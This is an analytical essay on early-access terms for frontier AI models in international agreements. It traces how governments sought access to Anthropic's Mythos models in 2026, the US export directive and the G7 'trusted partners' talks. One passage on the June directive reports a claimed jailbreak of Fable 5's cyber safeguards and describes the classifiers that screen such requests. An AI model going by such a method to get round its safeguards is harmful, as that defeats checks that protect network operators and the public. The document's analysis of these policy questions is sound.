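# Early access to advanced AI in international agreements: competition between states and its effect on safeguards

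## What early-access terms are and which agreements contain them

An early-access term is a rule in an international agreement that lets some parties use or test a technology before others. In artificial intelligence (AI), the technology is normally a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and other countries rely on those companies and the governments that regulate them for the newest systems. A leading state can therefore offer early access as a reward for joining an agreement, or reserve it for its allies.

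Screening and evaluation are the two safeguards applied before a finished model reaches a foreign user. Screening checks who will receive the system, for what use and under what security. Evaluation tests what the system can do and how it behaves before anyone deploys it. Both take time, so a state that negotiates for earlier delivery is also negotiating, intentionally or not, over how much time is left for these checks. How serious the effect is depends on what the state receives, and "early access" can mean several different things.

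### Six questions to ask of an early-access term

An early-access term risks later disputes unless it specifies which models it covers, how early members get them, how they access them, what they may use them for, what conditions they must meet, and how the arrangement can end. A hypothetical agreement that covers all six points might give members access to each new American model sixty days before public release, through an interface, to protect government networks. Members would have to log all use, and Washington could end the arrangement at any time.

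1. Who gets access? The recipient may be a whole government, a single agency, a national testing institute or the companies of a member state. A clause that names only "members" leaves it unclear whether the army counts.
2. To what? Through an interface, a user sends requests to a model that stays on the supplier's computers. Model weights, the trained parameters of a model, let the holder run it without the supplier. Chips let the holder train or run models of its own, and research results carry knowledge without any system at all.
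3. For what purpose? Testing, defence and general use are the main candidates.
4. How long before others? The lead may be days or years, and "others" may mean non-members, the general public or one particular rival.
5. On what conditions? A supplier can ask for security measures, usage logs or inspections, but also for things that have little to do with safety, such as exclusive use of its own cloud service.
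6. Who can revoke it? The power may lie with the company, with its government, with a treaty body or with nobody.

Whether a supplier can withdraw access depends largely on what the recipient holds. A supplier can close an interface within minutes, but it cannot recall weights that the recipient has copied. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed, which is hardly true of chips in someone else's data centre. The power to withdraw access reassures the supplier but worries the recipient, because a country that has planned around a foreign system and then loses it may, as Dennis and colleagues warn, end up more vulnerable and more dependent than before the offer.

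Members' lead time also ends once somebody publishes an open-weight model as good as the one they received early, and treaty drafters do not control when that happens. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run it.

### Testing, defending and deploying first

Access to evaluate a model lets the recipient measure what it can do. A government institute might spend three weeks before release testing whether a model can break into a well-defended server. The institute gets a finding, the quality of which depends on the terms of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators of frontier models often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous and reduces the confidence others can place in it. They also point out that the European Union's code of practice for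 general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, and they propose a taxonomy of access methods to fill the gap.

Testing access also carries a security risk. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026), a defence think tank in London, held workshops on the risks of third-party evaluation of closed models and used the workshops to develop an Access–Risk Matrix. So a testing institute needs screening as well, even though its purpose is to make the model safer.

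Access to defend one's own systems lets the recipient use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software. The operator of a power grid, for instance, can test its control systems with a new model and repair them before attackers can use a comparable one. Almost all the value of this access comes from getting the model before attackers do. Dennis and colleagues count sharing defensive cyber capabilities as a contribution to collective security, because it could stop attacks that would otherwise spread across borders.

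Priority deployment is the right to use a system, not only test it, before other states do. A government has this right if, for example, it can use a model for weapons research or industrial planning six months before its neighbours. Much of the attraction lies in relative gains, which are gains measured against what a rival gets. A lead in weapons research loses most of its value when the rival receives the same model, whereas a repaired power grid is worth at least as much to Finland if Norway's grid is also in good repair.

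These purposes affect the safeguards differently. Access for testing before release adds a check. Priority deployment discourages checks, because every week of testing shortens the lead by a week. Recipients seeking access for defense have good reasons to hurry, but the tool can find flaws in other people's networks as easily as in their own. A supplier would therefore want to screen them with particular care.

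### Staged access and exclusive access

In a simple case of screening, a foreign ministry asks an AI company for an account, and the company checks which agency will hold the login, what the agency plans to use it for and whether a hostile intelligence service could gain access. Under supplier competition, where providers of a technology compete for the same customers or allies, a ministry that fails one company's check may try a company with less demanding checks.

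With staged access, a supplier grants access in steps, each of which depends on a date, a test result or the recipient's conduct. For example, a company might first give a partner government access to a model with the model's cyber functions blocked, then unblock them after six months if auditors find no misuse in the usage logs. With exclusive access, a supplier reserves access for members or chosen partners. The members of an alliance might receive a model's weights, for instance, while outsiders cannot even buy an account.

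An agreement can combine staged and exclusive access, giving members access in steps and non-members none. A state outside the agreement may still reach the next step of a purely staged scheme by waiting or meeting the condition, but under an exclusive scheme it has to join, find another supplier or build the technology itself.

### Where access sits among the benefits a leading state can share

Early access belongs to a wider discussion of how countries without frontier companies might profit from AI. Dennis and colleagues use the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to support and accelerate international access to the economic or broader societal benefits of AI. They sort the options by stage of production:

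- Resources for development: computing power, skilled people, data and information about training methods.
- Access to finished systems: ready-made applications, an application programming interface (API) through which other software can call the model, or openly available weights.
- Financial proceeds: a portion of company profits or of tax revenue.

The typology sorts benefits by kind rather than timing, so early access to models falls under finished systems, and early access to chips or research results falls under resources. Most of the measures the report discusses for widening access, such as cheaper operation, public subsidies and lower prices in poorer countries, are for people who cannot afford a system already on sale. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost 20 dollars a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average annual income in low-income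 countries. A price cut would help there without giving anyone early access.

How much it matters which country gets access first depends on the motive for sharing. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives: inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination (a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control) and geopolitical aims. Being first matters little for growth, since a crop-advice application is as useful in Kenya if Tanzania has it too. Early access to someone else's model may even harm self-determination if it comes with a ban on developing a competing model, which Dennis and colleagues give as an example of how sharing can entrench dependence.

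The geopolitical motive explains why a state would offer early-access terms, and the report divides it into four aims. A leading state may want to draw others into common safety standards by making benefits conditional on participation, to calm a race, to strengthen collective security, or to win partners who will support it on export controls and other matters. It can offer early access in return for joining the safety standards or for a partner's support. The supplier gives up little by doing so and can repeat the offer with every new model.

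It is much less certain that benefit sharing calms a race. If the leader, the state ahead in a technology, credibly promises to share, the laggard behind it loses less by coming second and so has less reason to take risks. But Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that in some models of AI competition, sharing can have the opposite effect. If the leader shares the technology itself, the gap narrows, and a laggard that would have stayed out of the race may now think it can win. Early access to weights or research results might narrow the gap more directly than a share of profits would, so an argument for benefit sharing in general does not automatically support an early-access term.

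Another objection is that the offer of early access is worth little. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a shorter summary also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that users in over 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times and that API prices for advanced models are falling rapidly. If the market delivers a comparable system within months, an early-access term can give only a few months' head start. That head start can matter a great deal for defending a network, though it hardly matters for crop advice.

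### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Three arrangements from the autumn of 2026 come closest to early-access agreements. All three concern the safety of frontier models. Published accounts describe testing, warnings and internal controls, but no right for any state to receive a model before others.

The broadest of these agreements is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), opens with a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all",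 which is hard to reconcile with privileges for early recipients. Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

The most relevant promise comes from the developers. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they undertake to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems, to disclose known capabilities and risks, and to build in ways of shutting the systems down. The promise makes clear that access is for evaluation, but it only partly identifies the recipients, because it does not settle which country's experts count as qualified. It gives governments no date for access, no lead over other governments and no right to use the model. There is also little to hold a reluctant company to its word, since Libnanews (2026) notes that the French communiqué contained neither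 a timetable nor sanctions.

The talks between the United States and China are narrower, but they involve the two states that matter most. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to establish the channel later that month. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article that draws partly on CNBC, Bessent gave a speech in New York in November describing a dialogue in which each side would tell the other how it tests advanced models before release, without committing to slow development. Such a dialogue would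 let each side learn the other's testing methods, but would not give either side's testers access to the other's models.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Just before the meeting, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism for serious incidents was not yet operational. The clearest result was military. Bessent announced the day after the meeting that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and added that American laboratories had to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the interview as reported there, he gave no start date for the emergency mechanism and announced no exchange of models. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major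 breakthrough in it.

While the two governments were discussing how to test models, the United States was limiting China's access to the hardware that runs them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

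The White House accord is between the Trump administration and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), not between states. CNA (2026) reports that they met on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls that keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance. None of these milestones concerns foreign recipients, but the accord could affect them indirectly, since an auditor who finds a fault may delay a release for everyone, including allies.

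As of early December 2026, no binding treaty is known to grant any state access to a frontier model. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and obliges no party to supply a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, found that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, and that this had prompted several proposals for firmer agreements. Some such proposals would reserve benefits for members. Access has also come up outside treaties, for example in the G7 talks about "trusted partners" and in testing agreements between the US government and companies. The San Francisco Declaration, by contrast, deals with the supply chains behind AI.

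Nobody can yet observe how an early-access term works in an AI treaty, so the evidence has to come from the 2026 dispute over American AI models, from formal models and from older technologies. This evidence will apply only in part, because no police force enforces a treaty between states. The treaty's terms would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps them because breaking them would leave it worse off.

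### A hard case: the tester who repairs its own network

Suppose a company gives a government institute thirty days to test an unreleased model. To measure how well the model finds software flaws, the testers run it on a copy of their own tax office's network, where it finds forty. The institute warns the company that skilled users could do harm with the model, and gives up its access on the thirtieth day. It also sends the list of flaws to the tax office, which repairs them before the model goes on sale.

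The same run served as both evaluation and defence. The agreement named testing as the purpose, and the testers did test, but the tax office also got what defensive access would have given it, a repaired network ahead of everyone else. Because the same run served both purposes, a rule about what the institute may do with the model would not help. Even if the company closes the account on day thirty, it cannot take back the list.

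Other countries are no worse off if the flaws are in the tax office's own settings. But if the flaws are in a widely used commercial program, a government that fixes its own copy and tells no one leaves every other user exposed to a weakness it knows about. It could also pass the list of flaws to its intelligence service. Access for testing would then be very close to priority deployment, because it would give the government a real use, a lead over other states and a relative gain.

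The definitions fit this case if the purpose of access covers the use of the findings as well as the model. A sensible rule is to classify access by the most far-reaching use of either that the terms permit. By that rule, the institute had defensive access, whatever the agreement called it. To get closer to pure evaluation, the parties would have to specify who may see the results and require the institute to report each flaw to the software's maker, who can then repair it for all users.

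According to ABC Color, the Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common public repository. A list of unrepaired flaws would be highly sensitive, so it would presumably stay with whoever ran the test. That would give even a government with little interest in AI safety research a good reason to insist on being among the testers.

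## How governments competed for access to American models in 2026

Early access became a diplomatic problem in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations it had selected, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Other countries soon began asking to join.

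### A short list of recipients: April and May

Roughly 50 partners had access to the model at first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Those named in Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) include Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, all headquartered in the United States. Techzine reported that the partners could use the model only for defence. By the start of June they had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity.

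*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays reporting by Politico, says that the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also had the model and tested it for cyber defence and digital espionage. The article adds that in one government test the model found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours. Only a few foreign governments, including the British, could run evaluations at first.

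Governments without access to Anthropic's Mythos model worried that their banks and power companies could not use it to look for flaws, and that they could not study what an attacker with a similar model might do to them. Semafor reported on 13 May that Anthropic had refused European regulators' request for access. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, then said it would give the EU access to its latest model, an early case of competition between suppliers. The French company Mistral was also reportedly in talks with European banks about a cybersecurity model similar to Mythos.

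Semafor also cited a report that three Japanese banks had gained access to Mythos after a meeting between the US Treasury Secretary and Japan's prime minister. This does not prove that the meeting led to the access, since Anthropic may have been planning to admit the banks anyway. But a European finance minister reading the news in May could reasonably have concluded that talking to the US government worked better than applying to Anthropic.

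India's securities regulator, SEBI, set up a task force in May to assess the risks from tools like Mythos, while the country's software industry lobbied for access. Nasscom, the industry's association, wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian firms should be included in the programme because they maintain code used all over the world, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Nasscom was appealing to Anthropic's own reason for the programme, which was to protect widely used software.

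### Europe gets a place, and which model it got

Anthropic opened the programme to Europe at the start of June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get access, and that Anthropic had told the European Commission over the weekend. On 2 June the company announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, after consulting existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

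Anthropic chose members by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Telecoms operators and makers of widely used software meet that test more easily than financial regulators, whose job is to understand the risk to other people's systems. This may be part of the reason the EU's regulators had failed to get access while its cybersecurity agency succeeded.

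Anthropic did not publish the list. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a TechCrunch report, based on Financial Times reporting, that names fourteen countries "friendly to the U.S.", including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* lists NATO, ENISA and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix among the members. European banks were apparently still waiting for access on 16 June, when a Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, said Mythos was not available to any of them.

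Accounts disagree about which version of Claude Mythos Europe received. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, an essay published by Uppsala University, says that ENISA and NATO got access to Mythos 5 on 2 June. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also describes the agreement with ENISA as covering Mythos 5. But Anthropic's announcements rule out access to Mythos 5 on 2 June. Its post that day offered new members Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, when Anthropic invited everyone who already had the Preview to upgrade. So a European member could have used Mythos 5 for about three days before the US government intervened, and only if it had passed the security check by then.

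The launch on 9 June also divided users into two classes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, to the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, dangerous biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and redirect such requests to an older, weaker model. In Mythos 5, Anthropic had lifted the cyber safeguards. Anyone in the countries Anthropic served could now use Fable 5, and governments were competing for access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said that it would widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government".

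### The directive of 12 June

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

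Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence from his department before it could give either model to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so giving a French engineer in San Francisco access to the models counted as exporting them to France.

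Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A rule aimed at foreigners therefore also cut off American hospitals and banks. A treaty that reserves a model for nationals of member states would run into the same problem unless the supplier could verify users' nationality.

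Lutnick did not explain the reason in his letter, and the two sides gave different accounts of it. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the method essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which other models on the market could do without a jailbreak. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

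Outsiders cannot easily judge between Anthropic and the government, because the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic could point to thousands of hours of testing before launch, in which no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. But it had also disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. This gave the government some grounds for caution, but it does not explain why the government blocked a Danish user and not an American one, since a jailbreak works equally well for both.

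In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, members of Congress traced the order to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and called it a significant new application of export controls to advanced AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the order could begin a wider turn towards treating AI development as a matter of national security.

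Some early users, including the industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, still had Mythos Preview a week after the order, while ENISA was cut off, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Dragos and Cisco kept their access because the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. It is less clear why ENISA lost access. It may have moved to Mythos 5 already, or may still have been waiting for access when Anthropic closed it. In either case, the agency lost its place within two weeks of the Commission hearing that it had one.

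### "Trusted partners" at the G7 summit in Evian

The order came on a Friday, and the G7 leaders met the following Monday at Evian-les-Bains in France. At the opening dinner, several delegates raised with the American side, mainly with Lutnick, the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban so they could use frontier models from companies such as Anthropic. The Financial Times first reported the talks, which three diplomatic sources also described to Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times.

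The delegates had not settled who could be a partner. One source told Reuters that partners might be countries or companies. If a country is the partner, its government presumably decides which of its banks and agencies get the model, and the United States has to trust that government's screening. With companies as partners, the United States can approve a bank in Milan without giving anything to the Italian state. Partnerships with countries would have come close to an early-access term in an international agreement, while those with companies look more like export licences.

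Supporters of the scheme argued that better models would help the G7 countries build stronger cyber-defences against rivals, especially China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes this argument as framed in Washington's own terms. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, added that Europe's use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected, according to a second Reuters report, The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. On this view, a flaw in a Frankfurt bank also puts its trading partners in New York at risk.

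In remarks carried by Japan Today, President Emmanuel Macron of France said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He also expected progress on wider access in the coming weeks.

At the summit, the leaders discussed the trusted-partners scheme but did not adopt it. One of the diplomatic sources had already told Reuters not to expect a statement on it. In their joint statement of 17 June, the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

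Shah (2026), on a business technology site, writes that European and Asian partners wanted binding multilateral guarantees, and that the US delegation blocked any formal treaty and chose bilateral talks led by the Commerce Secretary. If true, this would show that Washington preferred to deal with countries one at a time. But the Reuters reports from the summit mention no proposal for a treaty and no American veto, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

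### The partial release and the end of the controls

The US government first restored access at home. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Annex A of Lutnick's letter of that day listed the approved organisations, which could access the model without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it was the version with the stronger safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

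In the same letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release the model to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Diplomats in Evian had used these words nine days earlier for allied countries or companies that might be exempted from the ban, but the Commerce Department applied them to a list of American organisations. Foreign nationals could get access by working for one of the listed organisations, so an Australian at an approved American bank had a better chance of using Mythos 5 than the Australian government did.

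Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that exporting either model no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted eighteen days. Anthropic also says they were lifted on 30 June, but it restored access on 1 July, which explains why some accounts, including Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's, say the order ended on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, as DW reported from a letter seen by Reuters. It had also committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models.

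Ending the licence requirement did not restore foreign users' access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide, but Mythos 5 returned for the group of US organisations that the government had approved separately, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*. The law no longer required permission for each export, but ICT Business reported in *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* that Anthropic was still working with the US government to broaden access beyond that group.

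The European Commission was among those waiting. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that it looked forward to "intensifying" discussions with Anthropic about Mythos and that it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). OpenAI had kept the promise it made in May, so the EU had a substitute when its first choice became unavailable, but not an independent one, because OpenAI answers to the same government as Anthropic. The fuller text of the article, republished as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), reports that government concerns had forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages in June, and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access to Anthropic's models again.

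### What became of the scheme, July to December

No G7 agreement on trusted partners is known as of early December 2026. Talks continued elsewhere, mostly between Washington and one partner at a time. In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to work out the scope of a technology dialogue expected to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier said beforehand that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Trump administration had long criticised Europe's rules on AI, and the Commission evidently thought Washington might ask for changes to them in exchange for access.

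The United Arab Emirates, which is not in the G7, in effect asked for a say in the screening as well as access to the model. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, wanted trusted and strategic partners to take part in controlling such technologies, so that they would apply similar standards and not have standards imposed on them. Few other governments seem to have asked for such a role so openly.

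NATO met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. The meeting would have been a natural place to discuss access to American models, since reports in June had named the alliance itself as a new Glasswing member. Stanciuc wrote just beforehand that European allies wanted access and were frustrated by the changes in American policy, but that the subject was expected to be discussed informally and hardly feature on the official agenda.

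By September, the White House had taken over the name "trusted partner" for an American programme, without taking on any known obligation to allied governments. The programme lets companies use the most advanced models before public release, but its rules were unclear to the companies trying to join, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The White House was already dictating in July which companies could have new models, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

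The United States then sought to delay access even for the UK, which had better access than any other ally. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, alongside the US government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the United States had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which relays reports by Politico and Bloomberg. A British official confirmed the request, which became public two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York.

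A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to comply. It released its next model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of US organisations and did not give it to the institute. It said it was coordinating with the government to include international partners as quickly as possible.

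The British case differs from the European one because the institute wanted to test the model. Its findings could have helped Anthropic repair weaknesses before a wider release, which would have benefited the United States too. Washington nevertheless treated the order of testing as a matter of national priority. It had a plausible security reason, because a tester who learns how well a model breaks into networks also learns something about American networks. As a result, one of the few experienced outside testers started later or not at all.

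By November, access to the newest version again depended on Anthropic's check of each applicant. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November to organisations that had passed its Cyber Verification Program, in which an organisation's tier determines what it may use the model for. According to The Tech Portal, Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, said on 21 November that it had gained access. It did not say which tier it was on or what it had done with the model. India had no members in Glasswing seven months earlier, but a mid-sized Indian company could now apply and apparently succeed. Nothing indicates that the Indian government had negotiated this access.

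Some American politicians wanted a more formal order of priority among countries. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argued in November that Australia should have priority access to the most capable American tools, and that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, which summarises an Australian newspaper report of her remarks, says that the government partly reversed the ban after a couple of months. The Commerce Department's letters, however, show that it partly lifted the ban after two weeks and withdrew it after eighteen days. Trahan may have meant the practical delay for foreign users, which lasted longer.

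Washington's conduct suggests that it preferred country-by-country deals to a common scheme. It opened a separate dialogue with the EU and made a separate request about the UK's testers, and Japan's banks may have benefited from a separate conversation in May. But the documents that determined who received Mythos 5 list organisations. Neither Annex A nor Anthropic's later verification programme gave any country a quota or a date. An allied government could ask for favours, but it might get permission only for a particular agency or bank, and the Americans could reconsider that permission at any time.

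### Bargaining for a place in the queue

Governments seeking access had little to offer in exchange. They could appeal to shared security, as von der Leyen did, or to America's reputation as a supplier, as Macron did. They could also cooperate in other areas. In late June, while their access to the leading models was still restricted, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. Joining did not immediately get them access to Mythos. There is no public record that anyone had promised it in return, but this suggests that cooperating in one area gained them little in another.

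Competition between suppliers gave buyers somewhat more options. The EU got an OpenAI model after Anthropic turned EU regulators away, and Mistral stood to gain customers whom the American companies would not serve. This shows that suppliers competed for governments as customers, but not whether any of them lowered its security requirements to win one. Anthropic kept its check for new members throughout the June expansion and had a tiered system in November. There is no public record of what OpenAI asked of the Commission before handing over GPT-5.5-Cyber.

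Revoking access was quick and easy for the side that ordered it. One letter on a Friday afternoon ended access for every foreign user of two models, with no notice period, no published reasons and no appeal for the governments affected. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe Europe as dependent on a capability that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can revoke. They argue that middle-sized countries should therefore build a model of their own. A more modest response would be to insist on notice and reasons in any future agreement, though such a clause would help only if the supplier were willing to honour it in an emergency.

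Macron's warning that buyers would stay away is harder to assess. If he was right, the June order reduced trust in the United States, and a leading state would have the kind of selfish reason to keep its promises of access that a self-enforcing agreement needs. But the EU and others kept asking for Mythos after the order, as one would expect if the model was too useful to refuse. Eighteen days is also too short for a bank or a ministry to change suppliers. If the order did reduce trust, the effect would appear later, when foreign governments declined to sign contracts.

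A treaty that gave its members a binding right of access would have given ENISA a legal claim in June, and might have given the UK's institute one in September. But the United States might have refused to sign it, or kept a national security exception and invoked that exception on 12 June anyway. The events of 2026 do not show which of these would have happened, because no government had a right to Mythos. They show how a leading state and its allies behave when access is discretionary, whereas an agreement with real obligations would give the leading state something to lose by breaking its word.

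The case is also little evidence of how rivals would compete, because every government that publicly asked for Mythos was an ally of the United States or on good terms with it, and nobody proposed giving it to China. Allies who wait six months for a better security tool have reason to complain, but they do not usually fear that a country that gets it earlier will use its lead to attack them. Between rivals that fear is the main concern, so being first matters much more.

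## Why states want to deploy first

A government may want a new model for what the model can do, or because a particular neighbour does not have it yet. The two motives look alike in a negotiation, but only the second makes states compete to get the model first, which gives them a reason to cut safety effort. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether the government would still be content if every other state received the model on the same day. The answer differs across the five main reasons for wanting priority: time to repair software, economic advantage, military advantage, influence over standards, and insurance against a later refusal.

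### Time to repair software

A new model may find flaws that older tools missed, and a government may need weeks or months to repair them. If attackers will eventually have an equally good tool, the government should want the model as long as possible before they do.

There is some evidence for each step. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Attackers also have AI, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

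Early access to a model that finds software flaws can shorten the time a state is exposed to attack. Suppose State A receives the model in week 0 and State B receives it in week 8. Each needs six weeks to repair its software, and attackers get a similar tool in week 4. State A finishes in week 6, after two weeks of exposure, while State B finishes in week 14, after ten. The weeks of exposure equal the week of access plus the repair time, minus the week in which attackers get their tool. A negative result means no exposure.

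| Attackers catch up in | A, 6-week repair | B, 6-week repair | A, 20-week repair | B, 20-week repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 2 weeks exposed | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Week 12 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Week 17 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Week 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If attackers take long enough to catch up, even a state that gets access eight weeks late can repair its systems in time. Slow repairs use up that extra time. A ministry with old systems and few engineers may gain more by halving its repair time than by getting access sooner.

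State A is equally exposed to attack whether state B gets the model in week 0 or week 8, so the two states are not rivals in defence. They become rivals only if the supplier can serve few customers at a time, or if A wants to exploit flaws that B has not yet repaired.

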